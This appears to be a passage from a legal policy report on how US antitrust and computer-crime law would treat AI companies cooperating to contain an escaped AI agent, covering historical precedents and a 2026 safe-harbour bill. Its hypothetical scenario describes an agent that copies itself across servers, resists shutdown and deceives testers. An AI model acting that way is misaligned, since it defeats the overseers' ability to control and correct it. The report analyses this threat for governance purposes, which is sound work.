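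The Justice Department said it did not intend to challenge the project. The distributors had agreed not to use it to raise prices, reduce output or quality, or otherwise profiteer, and FEMA and the health department were closely involved. The cooperation was to last no longer than the pandemic required.

In July, the Justice Department sent a second letter to Eli Lilly, Amgen, AstraZeneca and three other companies developing antibody treatments, letting them exchange information about factory capacity and raw materials, but not prices. Nobody knew yet which treatments would work, and the companies wanted to be ready to produce the successful ones in large quantities. This letter is the more useful precedent for AI companies because it concerned competitors' plans for unfinished products. Spare capacity is normally one of the riskier subjects for rivals to discuss, but officials accepted the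 exchange because it was limited to what the companies needed to expand supply.

Both letters concerned making more of a product or getting it to customers sooner, so they offer good support for pooling compute but very little for a joint halt.

### The Year 2000 law

In the 1990s many computer programs stored the year as two digits, so engineers feared that in 2000 computers would read the date as 1900, causing failures in banks, power stations and telephone networks. Companies needed to tell one another which products were faulty and how to fix them. Many said little, because their lawyers worried that an inaccurate statement could lead to a lawsuit and that joint repairs could raise antitrust problems.

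President Clinton proposed legislation in July 1998 and signed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act on October 19. Its antitrust exemption covered agreements made solely to correct or avoid a Year 2000 failure, or to share information that would help others do so. Congress excluded agreements to boycott anyone, divide a market, or fix prices or output. Companies didn't have to register or apply, and no agency supervised them. The exemption covered conduct until July 14, 2001, by which time any leftover problems would have come to light.

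The 1998 law is the best model for the early days of an AI emergency. Companies could act on the day Congress passed it, and its limits were short enough for an engineer to remember. It also protected work on a defect regardless of who was to blame or whether anyone had attacked a computer. The 2015 cyber law depends on a cybersecurity threat, so it may not cover a warning about a faulty training method. Wording modelled on the 1998 law could.

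The Year 2000 problem was easier to legislate for, however. Everyone knew the date years ahead, and people seldom disputed what counted as a date failure. Congress took three months to pass the law and still finished more than a year before the deadline. It would be much harder to define a dangerous fault in an AI model clearly enough to keep companies from using the exemption for ordinary product planning.

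### The oil companies' standing agreement

Arab oil producers cut off exports to the United States in October 1973. The following year the United States and other importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) and promised to share oil in a future shortage. Only the oil companies knew where the tankers were and which refineries could take which kinds of crude, so governments needed the companies to exchange this information and redirect cargoes together. Such a plan closely resembles dividing up markets, which antitrust law generally prohibits.

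The Energy Policy and Conservation Act, which President Ford signed in December 1975, gave American oil companies an antitrust defence when they carried out an approved voluntary agreement to implement the International Energy Agency's programme. The agreement followed in 1976, more than two years after the 1973 oil embargo began. Much as under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, government officials attended the companies' meetings, and transcripts were kept of what the companies said. The defence did not cover conduct meant to injure competition.

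Because permission was already in place, companies and governments could rehearse, and the IEA ran several practice allocations. Governments did not activate the full sharing system in its first five decades. They came to prefer releasing oil from emergency stocks, which the American defence did not clearly cover until Congress extended it to coordinated stock releases in 1998. The Energy Department was still announcing meetings under the agreement nearly half a century after the crisis that produced it.

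Permissions for AI defenders would also become outdated, and much sooner. An agreement written in 2026 that named particular detection methods or models could be useless by the summer of 2027. It would be better for the agreement to describe tasks, such as finding copies of the rogue system, repairing flaws and supplying compute for that work, and leave the methods to plans of action that the sponsor can approve quickly.

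### The carmakers and the smog

Opponents of an exemption can point to the American carmakers. In the 1950s they set up a joint programme to study the exhaust fumes that caused smog in Los Angeles, and in 1955 they agreed to share patents on pollution controls without paying royalties. This meant that any company that found a solution would let the others use it, but also that no company could gain much by finding one first.

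In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that the companies had conspired since 1953 to remove competition in developing and installing pollution controls, partly by agreeing on when they would all introduce a device. Some of the most striking evidence came from California, where the carmakers had told the state that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved devices from independent manufacturers, which meant new cars would soon have to carry them. The carmakers then said they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models.

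The companies denied wrongdoing. The case ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces, so no judge decided whether the allegations were true. The decree barred the companies from conspiring to delay pollution controls, restricted their exchange of confidential technical information, and made them license existing patents to others without royalties. States, cities and farmers also sued, with limited success.

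In the smog case, the carmakers allegedly held back the safety device, whereas AI companies in a joint halt would hold back the dangerous product. A closer parallel to the carmakers' alleged conduct would be an agreement that no AI developer will add an expensive safeguard, such as constant monitoring of its agents, until all of them are ready. Each company would save money and none would look careless. A project to write common safety standards could easily lead to such an agreement, perhaps without anyone intending it. The independent manufacturers' devices undermined the carmakers' claim, so any permission for AI companies to cooperate ought to leave every participant, and everyone outside the project, free to do more than the group has agreed. European regulators later penalised German carmakers over an arrangement similar to the one alleged in the smog case.

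### The precedents side by side

The smog case is in the table as the example of cooperation without permission.

| Who and why | Instrument | Time to permission | Allowed | Forbidden | Supervision | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical suppliers, COVID-19 shortages | Section 708 agreement | 143 days from delegation | Coordinated production and distribution | Anything outside the written plans | FEMA in the chair, antitrust officials present | Five-year term, to August 2025 unless renewed |
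| Medical distributors, spring 2020 | Business review letter | 11 days after the fast procedure opened | Joint sourcing and delivery of equipment | Raising prices, cutting output or quality | FEMA and the health department took part | Limited to the pandemic |
| Antibody developers, summer 2020 | Business review letter | Official target of seven days | Exchange about capacity and materials | Exchange about prices | Little beyond the terms of the letter | Limited to the pandemic |
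| All industries, Year 2000 bug | Temporary statute | Three months to pass, then no wait | Joint repairs and warnings | Boycotts, dividing markets, fixing prices or output | None | Expired July 14, 2001 |
| Oil companies, embargo of 1973 | Statute and standing agreement | More than two years | Sharing data and redirecting oil in an IEA emergency | Conduct meant to injure competition | Officials at meetings, transcripts | Still in place decades later |
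| Carmakers, smog | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Concerted delay, under the later decree | None | Lawsuit and consent decree, 1969 |

### What would work within hours or days

Only the Year 2000 law and, for as long as Congress keeps it in force, the 2015 cyber law let companies act without asking anyone. In the first day or two of an emergency, that matters more than any other feature. A Justice Department letter issued within seven days would come too late for the first response, but it could still reassure companies about cooperating in the second and third weeks of a long clean-up. The department could also promise in advance to answer within a day, because nothing in the procedure requires it to take a week.

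Setting up a new Section 708 agreement would take at least ten days, because of the ten-day consultation with the antitrust agencies. It would take seventeen days if the sponsor waited until the consultation ended to announce the first meeting. Both figures assume that one meeting is enough, that every official signs immediately, and that the sponsor can use FEMA's existing rules for voluntary agreements, as other departments have done. New rules normally have to be published 30 days before they take effect. In 2020, when hospitals were short of masks, the government took 143 days to set up an agreement.

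Congress added a shortcut in 2009. If an event "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure", the president can personally determine that a particular agreement is necessary. The sponsor can then skip the ten-day consultation, and the government publishes the rule and the notice of the meeting as soon as practicable. But the shortcut does not clearly remove the need for the Attorney General's approval and written finding. It also applies only after some infrastructure has been harmed. If A's agent had copied itself to a thousand servers without damaging anything, the president would have to argue that occupying the servers had already degraded them.

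Some of the safeguards are also awkward in a fast emergency. Before each meeting held to carry out the agreement, the companies must notify the sponsor and the antitrust agencies, and the sponsor must notify Congress in writing, but the engineers may be on calls every hour. Emails would probably satisfy these rules, and a few officials could take turns on the calls. The public notice before a drafting meeting could also alert a rogue system, because an agent with internet access could read the Federal Register. The sponsor can close a meeting to the public, but the ordinary procedure still requires a notice of its time, place and nature.

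These difficulties mostly disappear if the government and the companies sign the agreement before anything goes wrong. For military sealift, the Maritime Administration has had a Section 708 agreement with shipping companies since the 1990s, under which they commit capacity in stages for use in a war or national emergency. A similar agreement for AI could last five years and name the officials who may activate it. If a system escaped, those officials would only have to confirm that the event met the conditions for activating it.

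### Applying Section 708 to lending, pooling and halting

For step 2, lending a model or staff, Section 708 would mainly be a backup. The loan is probably lawful under ordinary antitrust law, and the 2015 cyber law probably covers it if the agent has broken into computers. Section 708 would matter more if Congress let the 2015 law lapse or if the agent had not attacked anything. The rules also require participants to be reasonably representative of their industry, so B and A could not easily keep the programme to themselves, which addresses some of the complaints a smaller developer might make about being left out.

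B would have to accept more outside scrutiny in return. Federal officials could inspect and copy its records of the loan, and the public could request them. The government can withhold trade secrets and classified material, so B's weights and test results should stay private, though B's lawyers would want that written into the plan of action. The plan should also specify who may use the model, for what, and when B can withdraw it. Otherwise A's engineers could lose the legal defence by using the model for a task that nobody had thought to include.

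Step 3, pooling compute, is the best fit. The sealift and pandemic agreements both deal with scarce capacity that belongs to competitors, and chips and data centres are a close parallel. Under ordinary antitrust law, the companies would take a serious risk by agreeing on which customers to cut first. An approved plan would let them do so, for instance by protecting every company's hospital and emergency service customers and delaying large training runs.

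Section 708 also gives companies a defence when customers sue them for breach of contract. The company must show that the breach was caused predominantly by action taken during an emergency to carry out an approved agreement. It must still limit the customer's loss as far as it can, for example by offering older chips or a later slot. Neither the 1984 research act nor a business review letter provides this defence.

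The government could also get compute without any agreement among the companies. Another part of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. The government could place such contracts with B and C, and Congress has shielded companies from damages for complying with orders under the Act. That could be quicker than Section 708, but officials would have to know what to order and from whom, which A's engineers would be trying to find out. Unlike Section 708, the power to give contracts priority expires unless Congress renews it.

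Section 708 could add the most at step 5, a joint halt, because no other existing instrument is likely to protect one. Congress excluded agreements on output from the protection of the Year 2000 law, but not from Section 708. Until 2009, the section covered agreements to help defend the country through preparedness programmes and "the expansion of productive capacity and supply", so an agreement to produce less would hardly have qualified. Congress then replaced this wording with the simpler aim of helping to provide for the national defence, which a temporary halt to a dangerous training method could arguably serve.

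A plaintiff could reasonably object that the section's heading still refers to expanding production capacity and supply, and that the Act as a whole is about getting industry to produce what the country needs. The Attorney General would also have to find that nothing less anticompetitive would work. That finding seems achievable for a two-week halt to one training method during an investigation into why it had produced an agent that escaped. It would be much harder for a general slowdown to give safety research time to catch up, because the Attorney General would have to explain why separate decisions by the companies, government orders or new legislation would not be enough.

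The larger obstacle is that the companies cannot use Section 708 without the president. Administration officials have criticised the companies' request for a broad exemption, and Trump has vowed never to stifle AI. A sponsor would also have to supervise the halt actively, which probably means needing people who can tell whether a company is secretly training a model. And the agreement would bind only the developers that signed it. If SpaceXAI or a Chinese developer stayed out, the others would be legally protected if they stopped, but might still decide that they would lose too much by stopping.

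## What would the safe harbours proposed for AI permit, and could they be abused?

Existing law protects companies that warn one another about an agent that has broken into something. It gives much less protection to a company that notices trouble before a break-in, and little to companies that want to jointly refuse service or halt work, unless the government sponsors their agreement. A bill called the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would fill most of these gaps. Senators Adam Schiff (D-California) and Jim Banks (R-Indiana) introduced it on July 23, 2026, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House the same day.

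The sponsors have presented the bill mainly as a defence against China. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, leads with Anthropic's discovery that Chinese labs had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. But the bill also covers rogue systems. It would let companies agree to delay their models, which the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does not allow.

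### What the bill would protect

In the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, everything depends on a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", which means the potential for AI to do at least one of six things. In shortened form, the AI could:

- fall into the hands of a "covered nation" (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran) through theft, distillation or secret development, in a way that significantly threatens national security
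- substantially help someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure, or make its operators lose control of it, with a significant effect on security or public health
- substantially reduce the ability of the people responsible for it to oversee, contain, disable or terminate it, including by deceiving or evading them
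- improve itself or other AI autonomously, with a substantial risk of any of the results above
- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits a covered nation

The fourth item is close to a definition of a rogue system. Because "potential" is enough, companies would not have to wait for an attack. Developer A could report that a model had lied to its testers, because deception makes evaluators' work harder. The 2015 Act probably doesn't cover such a report. A could also warn others about an agent that had not broken into any system and paid for its own servers, provided A could no longer switch it off.

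The same word means the list excludes little. Almost any frontier model that programs well has some potential to help with a cyber weapon, so companies could cite a covered risk to justify nearly any decision about a new model. Limits on what the safe harbour permits have to come from the rest of the bill.

Two rules set out what companies may do about these risks. The first lets two or more "non-Federal entities", a term that covers cloud companies, security firms and startups as well as frontier developers, exchange information or assistance. Assistance includes "software, hardware, data, personnel, and other resources". The second lets the same companies "coordinate or enter into agreements" to delay or otherwise limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. Before they start, they must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division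 a written notice detailing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

Both rules require an "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, although the drafters allow other purposes to account for "an insubstantial part" of the action. If B lends A a model and hopes to earn some goodwill, a court would probably call the goodwill insubstantial. But measures against distillation protect the companies' revenue as well as national security, and a plaintiff could argue that revenue was at least half the reason for them. Distillation, the sponsors' favourite example, may therefore be harder to defend in court than a rescue from a rogue agent, in which the helpers give up chips and staff and sell nothing.

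The companies would have to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that both were more likely than not. The 2015 Act contains no such clause. Judges can rarely settle motive at the start of a case, so companies relying on the exemption would usually have to hand over emails and let plaintiffs question their executives before the judge ruled on it. If the defence failed, they would owe triple damages, as they would without the exemption.

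A company that receives help loses the exemption if it uses the help for something else or has not set up "reasonable internal controls" to prevent that. On a natural reading, only the recipient loses it. If company B helped company A, and A's engineers used B's model to improve their own product, B would keep its exemption. Without it, B could owe the whole judgment.

The assistance rule does not permit price-fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop companies that fail to prove their defence. Even companies acting in good faith could face an injunction if the Attorney General showed that they were likely to increase the covered risks overall.

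This last power would let a court end an agreement to do less safety testing without having to decide whether anyone had lied about its purpose. The delay rule covers limits on testing and evaluation, so developers could agree to run fewer dangerous tests of the kind that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The same wording would also let them agree to do less safety testing, much as the government accused carmakers in 1969 of holding back pollution controls together.

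In June Latta offered an earlier version of the bill, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), under which companies would also have notified the Federal Trade Commission. Either agency could have removed the immunity by determining that the companies were not acting in good faith. Schiff and Banks left the Commission out and gave that decision to the courts. They also narrowed the bill by dropping threats to "national economic security" from the item on infrastructure. A more important change broadened it. The June version protected exchanges of information for coordinating a delay, as did the amendment that Schiff and Banks filed on July 13, printed in the Congressional Record. The bill of July 23 protects the agreement to delay itself.

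### The emergency under the bill

The table assumes that the bill is law and that A's agent has escaped and copied itself to several cloud companies.

| Step | Applicable rule | Likely result | How the companies could lose the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange warning signs and account data | Assistance | Protected, even before any attack | They add prices, costs or unrelated customer data |
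| 2. Lend an unreleased model or staff | Assistance | Protected | A uses the loan for its own products |
| 3. Pool compute | Assistance, and perhaps delay | Protected | They agree to suspend training without giving notice, or divide up customers |
| 4. Jointly refuse service | Disputed | Uncertain | A court treats the refusal as a boycott |
| 5. Jointly halt training or release | Delay | Protected after notice | A plaintiff uncovers a commercial motive |

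Companies that pool compute may have to give notice under the delay rule, because the chips would most likely come from training runs. If B and C each decide which of their own runs to interrupt, they are only providing hardware. If they agree with each other to interrupt them, they are limiting training, and the rule requires notice first. A careful lawyer would send notice even if the companies decided separately.

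A joint refusal is an excluded boycott under the assistance rule, but the drafters attached the exclusions to that rule alone. If the cloud companies agreed to close every account running copies of A's agent, they would be limiting the deployment and use of AI, so they would seem to fit the delay rule, which has no exclusion for boycotts.

This may be deliberate. The exclusions apply only to the assistance rule in all three versions of the bill, from June to July 23, and courts tend to presume that drafters who include a limit in one clause but not the next do so on purpose. Just Security, whose authors had input into the bill, also expects the delay rule to protect developers who jointly restrict a new model to trusted partners so that Chinese labs cannot distil it. Developers could hardly do that without jointly turning other customers away.

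There are also good arguments that the words "otherwise limiting" do not cover group boycotts. Courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly, and a judge may doubt that Congress would legalise boycotts through that phrase. Senator Adam Schiff's office lists boycotts, without qualification, among the things that stay illegal. The companies' position also weakens as they refuse service more widely. Closing accounts that run the agent limits AI in the ordinary sense, but cutting off an entire hosting company for ignoring warnings would also take down the shops, clinics and newspapers on its servers, which is hard to describe as limiting the use of AI. A court would probably accept the account closures more readily, but it might not accept either.

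**Can the companies give notice in time?** They easily can, because the bill has no waiting period and the Justice Department does not have to reply. A, B and C could agree on a halt by telephone and email their notice before anyone stopped a training run. The text requires notice only for delays and other limits, although Schiff's office describes it as due before "any coordinated action". Engineers could therefore exchange stolen credentials without giving notice first. Officials must keep the notice from the public, so an escaped agent could not read it as it could a notice in the Federal Register.

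The contents of the notice are harder to get right than the timing, because the companies must describe a specific risk when they know least about it. On the first night, company A may blame its training method, then learn two days later that the fault lay in the test environment. It would be safer to describe the danger, such as an agent that copies itself and resists shutdown, than the suspected cause. The companies could send another notice when they learned more.

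Giving notice also creates evidence of an agreement. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, the subscribers' weakest point is proving that the developers agreed to anything. Companies that had notified the Justice Department could hardly deny an agreement, so they would have to rely entirely on the exclusive-purpose defence. Some invented numbers show when giving notice would be worthwhile. Suppose the possible judgment is $300 million. If three developers slow down after a few vague conversations, plaintiffs might have a 30 per cent chance of proving an agreement and then an 80 per cent chance of winning, for an expected cost of $72 million. If the developers give notice and their defence fails one time in five, the expected cost is $60 million, which is not much lower. But a halt that others can verify needs written commitments and inspections, which would prove the agreement anyway. The expected cost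 of that kind of halt would be $240 million without the bill and $60 million with it.

So the bill would greatly help companies that openly commit to slowing down, but do little for those that slow down through a tacit understanding. This suits an emergency, because no company would then rely on a tacit understanding with a rival.

### How far the delay rule reaches

The delay rule is not restricted to emergencies and has no time limit. Outside an emergency, developers could plausibly use it to allow a longer government review. A recent executive order called for a voluntary 30-day review of new frontier models before release. Just Security points out that several developers might be willing to give officials more time, but each would fear falling behind if it did so alone.

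The rule could also protect a much larger agreement. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, reports that on November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip people, and for requiring developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. If Congress passed the bill, OpenAI and its rivals could write such limits into a contract, name autonomous self-improvement as the risk and notify the Justice Department. The contract could run for ten years, and the companies would have a defence as long as courts believed their motives.

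### What Amodei, Felstead and the commenters asked for

Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for less in September, at least in his wording. The Indian Express quotes him as writing that the American government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would help companies warn each other and plan together. It would not clearly cover lending a model or carrying out a halt that the companies agreed on, though his essay as a whole called for slower development.

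If Amodei used "issue" to mean that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission would grant the waiver, subscribers like those in *Buist* could still have sued. The senators' bill, introduced seven weeks before his essay, is therefore broader than his request and more useful to his company.

Amodei has since shifted his emphasis from permission to legal requirements. In a second essay, on November 30, he suggested that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. According to Ya Libnan, he would also let officials stop a training run or a launch, because he thinks only a statute will reach every developer. For step 5, this would have one advantage over an exemption, because it would bind developers who don't want to join. It would not help with the first four steps, which no one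 proposes to make compulsory.

Nicholas Felstead's 2025 paper surveyed legislation and agency reforms. His main examples of useful cooperation were joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources, roughly the first three steps. Ordinary antitrust law is already most lenient toward these steps, so a safe harbour limited to them would mostly add legal certainty. That certainty may be what companies need if in-house lawyers are as cautious as people in the industry say.

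Others wanted the agencies to act without Congress. When the Justice Department and the Commission consulted on new guidelines, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute all urged them to address cooperation on AI risks. All three groups are usually sceptical of regulation, so the idea has support beyond the safety organisations. In April the Trump administration pledged to help the private sector coordinate against distillation, but Just Security reported after the bill's introduction that the agencies had still issued no guidance on AI security.

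Guidance would be quicker to issue than a statute and easier to correct, but it would not stop customers or states from suing. The agencies could also withdraw it, as they did their collaboration guidelines in 2024.

### Would an exemption entrench the largest companies?

Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson made the best-known objection at Georgetown University on September 15. He was giving a personal opinion and said that the president would set policy. He argued that companies that ask for regulation are "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". If they also want an antitrust exemption, he said, "everyone should be deeply suspicious", and he later called asking for both moat-digging.

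His argument needs both halves, and the bill contains only one. It imposes no duty on a company that doesn't use it, so if three developers agreed to stop training, every other developer could continue and might gain a good deal. A Mozilla report in September put the gap between the leading closed American models and their open-weight competitors at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. If the leaders halted for half a year out of greed, cheaper models might catch up.

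Greedy market leaders would also want safety rules that slow their challengers, because a private halt would then carry much less risk of losing ground. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats" and are vulnerable. That vulnerability gives them a reason to seek such rules, though von Thun was talking about safety rules in general and thought many of the safety concerns were sincere. Congress may well consider the antitrust exemption and new safety rules together. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a cosponsor of the exemption, is rewriting a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would add audits for companies that use AI to build AI.

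Congress could partly avoid this problem by granting the mandate or the delay rule but not both, since developers have no need to agree on a pace if a statute sets one for everyone. It could grant the assistance rule in either case, because lending a model to a company in trouble doesn't keep anyone out of the market.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", but he was attacking the audits and assessments in the second essay, not the antitrust waiver. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", he wrote, whereas firms that adapt small models for particular businesses cannot. This is a serious point about mandates, but it doesn't apply well to the bill, because using the exemption would take a letter, some internal controls and a few days of a lawyer's time. According to Just Security, smaller companies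 have more to gain, because they can least afford to have lawyers analyse an unclear law.

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that if AI is as consequential as its makers claim, its rules cannot be "written by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". The bill does little to address this objection. Cohere could use the exemption, but other companies would not have to invite it to join them. Companies using the exemption would not have to consult outsiders or publish what they had agreed, and officials would have to keep the notice secret. By contrast, a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act has to include a reasonably representative set of companies and produces a transcript that officials can read.

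The wording of the delay rule makes this worse, because it lets companies agree to limit "artificial intelligence", not just their own. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of the world's computing capacity, and all of them develop models or own part of a company that does. Suppose they agreed not to host a competitor's open-weight model on the ground that it could help someone build a cyber weapon. Even if they were right about the danger, they would also be removing a cheap rival, which might see only three separate refusals and never learn of the notice. If the rival sued, the companies would have to prove that commercial advantage had played no substantial part.

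Lina Khan objected that existing law can already deal with dangerous or untested products. That may be true of products on sale, but an agent that escapes from a test is not on sale. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse, though they too propose a structure for safety talks.

The bill's list of supporters is some evidence that it is not a ruse. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists 14 organisations, of which Google is the only frontier developer. The others include the Future of Life Institute, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and the Alliance for Secure AI, which in November joined a lawsuit to stop five developers from releasing new models. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued that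 once companies can coordinate without legal risk "they lose the excuse for staying silent". That is a good reason to pass the assistance rule, even if the companies exaggerate their fear of the law. It is a weaker reason to pass the delay rule, because customers could lose out even if the companies acted honestly.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust specialists whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities deserved special protection, and they mostly opposed an exemption. Their answers are relevant to the delay rule but have little bearing on warnings or loans. One feared that technology would soon make any rules Congress wrote obsolete, and preferred guidance because agencies can amend it. The bill reduces this risk by listing dangers and kinds of conduct and leaving out detection methods and model sizes. Another specialist thought the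 large developers had already proved that they do not act on the right incentives, and wanted regulation in advance. At least one would accept an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, fearing a "slippery slope" without it.

### Do the safeguards work?

Just Security considers it "highly unlikely" that companies could abuse the bill. This seems right for the first three steps, since a cartel gains little from lending engineers and the bill still forbids exchanging prices and dividing markets.

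The delay rule is less reassuring, because the bill tests the companies' motives but not whether the restriction goes further than the danger requires. Judges ask that second question under the rule of reason, and the Attorney General has to answer it before approving an agreement under the Defense Production Act. Suppose A, B and C are making a good profit on their current models and agree to hold back the next ones for a year, citing the risk of cyber weapons. They notify the Justice Department, and the notice stays secret. If their emails mention profit margins, a plaintiff who obtains them will probably win. If the executives really are frightened, or merely careful about what they write, the companies will probably win, even if a delay of six weeks would have been enough.

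The Justice Department's power to seek an injunction would not make up for this. It applies when the companies cannot prove their purpose or when their agreement increases the covered risks. A delay that makes the world slightly safer while enormously harming customers meets neither condition. The same power could also endanger a justified halt. One of the covered risks is that China deploys dangerous AI, so an administration that dislikes slowdowns could argue that any American halt increases the risk by giving China time. A court would have to weigh competing forecasts about Chinese laboratories, perhaps while copies of A's agent were still running.

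Congress could fix much of this with a short amendment. It could limit a halt to the participants' own models, have it expire after 30 days unless the companies sent a new notice with their reasons, and require them to show that no milder measure would work. A separate rule for joint refusals could cover only accounts or hosts running the rogue system, require notice to the party cut off, and end each refusal once the system was gone. Companies fighting a real escape could accept all of these conditions, and most would hinder only companies that wanted a longer pause in competition.

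### Where the bill stands

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. Its sponsors have tried to pass it both as a separate bill and as an amendment to the defence policy bill, to which members like to attach other measures because Congress passes it every year.

The separate bill has barely moved. The bill-tracking site wtfvote.us lists the Senate version, S. 5105, under the Judiciary Committee (*A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*, 2026). The House version had nine cosponsors, five of them Republicans, in an early count by the American Institute of Physics (*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026).

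Accounts conflict on whether senators got an AI antitrust exemption into the defence bill. Gold (2026) reported for Semafor on September 17 that they "had secured" a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year, but the article's headline is *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The Congressional Record shows that Schiff and Banks filed their amendment on July 13 and that it was "ordered to lie on the table", which means that a senator could call it up later. The next day a motion to open debate on the bill failed by 50 votes to 46, with 60 needed, and Democrats opposed it because of the conflict with Iran and the size of the budget, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Most likely, the senators had reached an understanding with the bill's managers, but the Senate never voted on it.

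The House passed its own defence bill on July 22, by 219 votes to 206. Latta's amendment was probably not in it, because he and the other sponsors introduced the separate bill the next day and did not claim in their announcement that the House had just approved the same idea.

As of mid-November, the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a joint text, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle it together with defence spending (Defense Daily's *Kaine*), which would put it in a crowded December with the spending deadline and the renewal of the 2015 cyber law. Members of both parties are pushing to use the joint text for stricter controls on chip exports to China. Negotiators could also add the antitrust exemption, since they can include provisions that neither chamber has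 voted on, but there is no public sign that they have agreed to do so. In the autumn, lawmakers and others questioned whether Amodei's waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's summary of a report in The Hill.

If the exemption is left out of the defence bill, it will probably lapse. Democrats won both chambers on November 3 and take over the committees when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Bills still pending at that point will die, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

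They would start from a fairly good position. Schiff and Banks both have Senate terms until January 2031, and Schiff will be in the majority. Whitesides and a Republican cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran, will help lead a new House caucus on AI safety, which plans to write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. But the new majority is also interested in investigations and mandatory rules, and if Congress writes those rules, it will have to decide whether it also wants the companies to make their own.

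## What liability, apart from antitrust, would companies face for intervening?

The Schiff-Banks bill would lift only antitrust liability. If Congress passed it and B's engineers then deleted a copy of A's agent from a clinic's server and crashed its booking system, the clinic could still sue B. Prosecutors could treat the entry as a crime, and B's shareholders could ask why it was working for a competitor. Some of these risks are small, and contracts signed in advance would reduce them further. The legal risk of entering other people's machines is larger, and the companies cannot remove it by agreement among themselves.

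### Breaking in to delete a copy

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as printed in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Sending a command that intentionally causes damage is a more serious offence. The Act defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data" or of a program, so deleting a copy of A's agent from a stranger's server would seem to count, even though the owner never wanted the copy there.

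The maximum sentence for a first offence of intentional damage is ten years if the damage affects at least ten computers in a year, costs the victims at least $5,000 or threatens public safety. Otherwise it is usually one year. The Act also punishes conspiracy, so prosecutors could charge B for planning the clean-up even if only A's engineers carried it out. Moving the work abroad would give the companies little protection, because the Act covers foreign computers whose use affects American commerce.

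The Act exempts only authorised operations by American law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. It therefore gives a company no right to strike back at a machine that is attacking it, let alone to clean one that is attacking somebody else. The Department of Justice's *Best Practices for Victim Response and Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2015) advises victims to keep out of other systems because "regardless of motive, doing so is likely illegal", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Department of Justice Issues Best Practices Guidance on Cyber Incidents*.

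This rule makes sense because hackers usually work through computers they have taken over, so a company that strikes back tends to hit another victim. In 2017 Representative Tom Graves of Georgia proposed a bill to let victims of persistent intrusions leave their own networks to identify or disrupt an attacker, once they had notified the FBI. The bill, which never left committee, would still have forbidden them to destroy other people's information on a third party's computer.

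Anyone charged for intervening could plead necessity, the defence that they broke the law to prevent a greater harm. But in *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001) the Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts can recognise that defence when Congress has not put it in the statute. Prosecutors would probably decline to charge engineers who had stopped a disaster, though they could still bring charges for up to five years.

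The machine's owner can also sue within two years. The easiest qualifying harm to show is a loss of $5,000, which includes the reasonable cost of responding to the intrusion. An owner who hired specialists to trace an unknown intruder might well spend that much before learning that the intruder had good intentions.

State law on property damage is more favourable to rescuers. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the California Supreme Court held that San Francisco's chief official did not have to pay the owner of a house he had blown up to stop a fire. Courts still excuse people who damage property in the reasonable belief that this is necessary to avert a public disaster. This defence would help B against a trespass claim but might not help against a claim under the federal Act.

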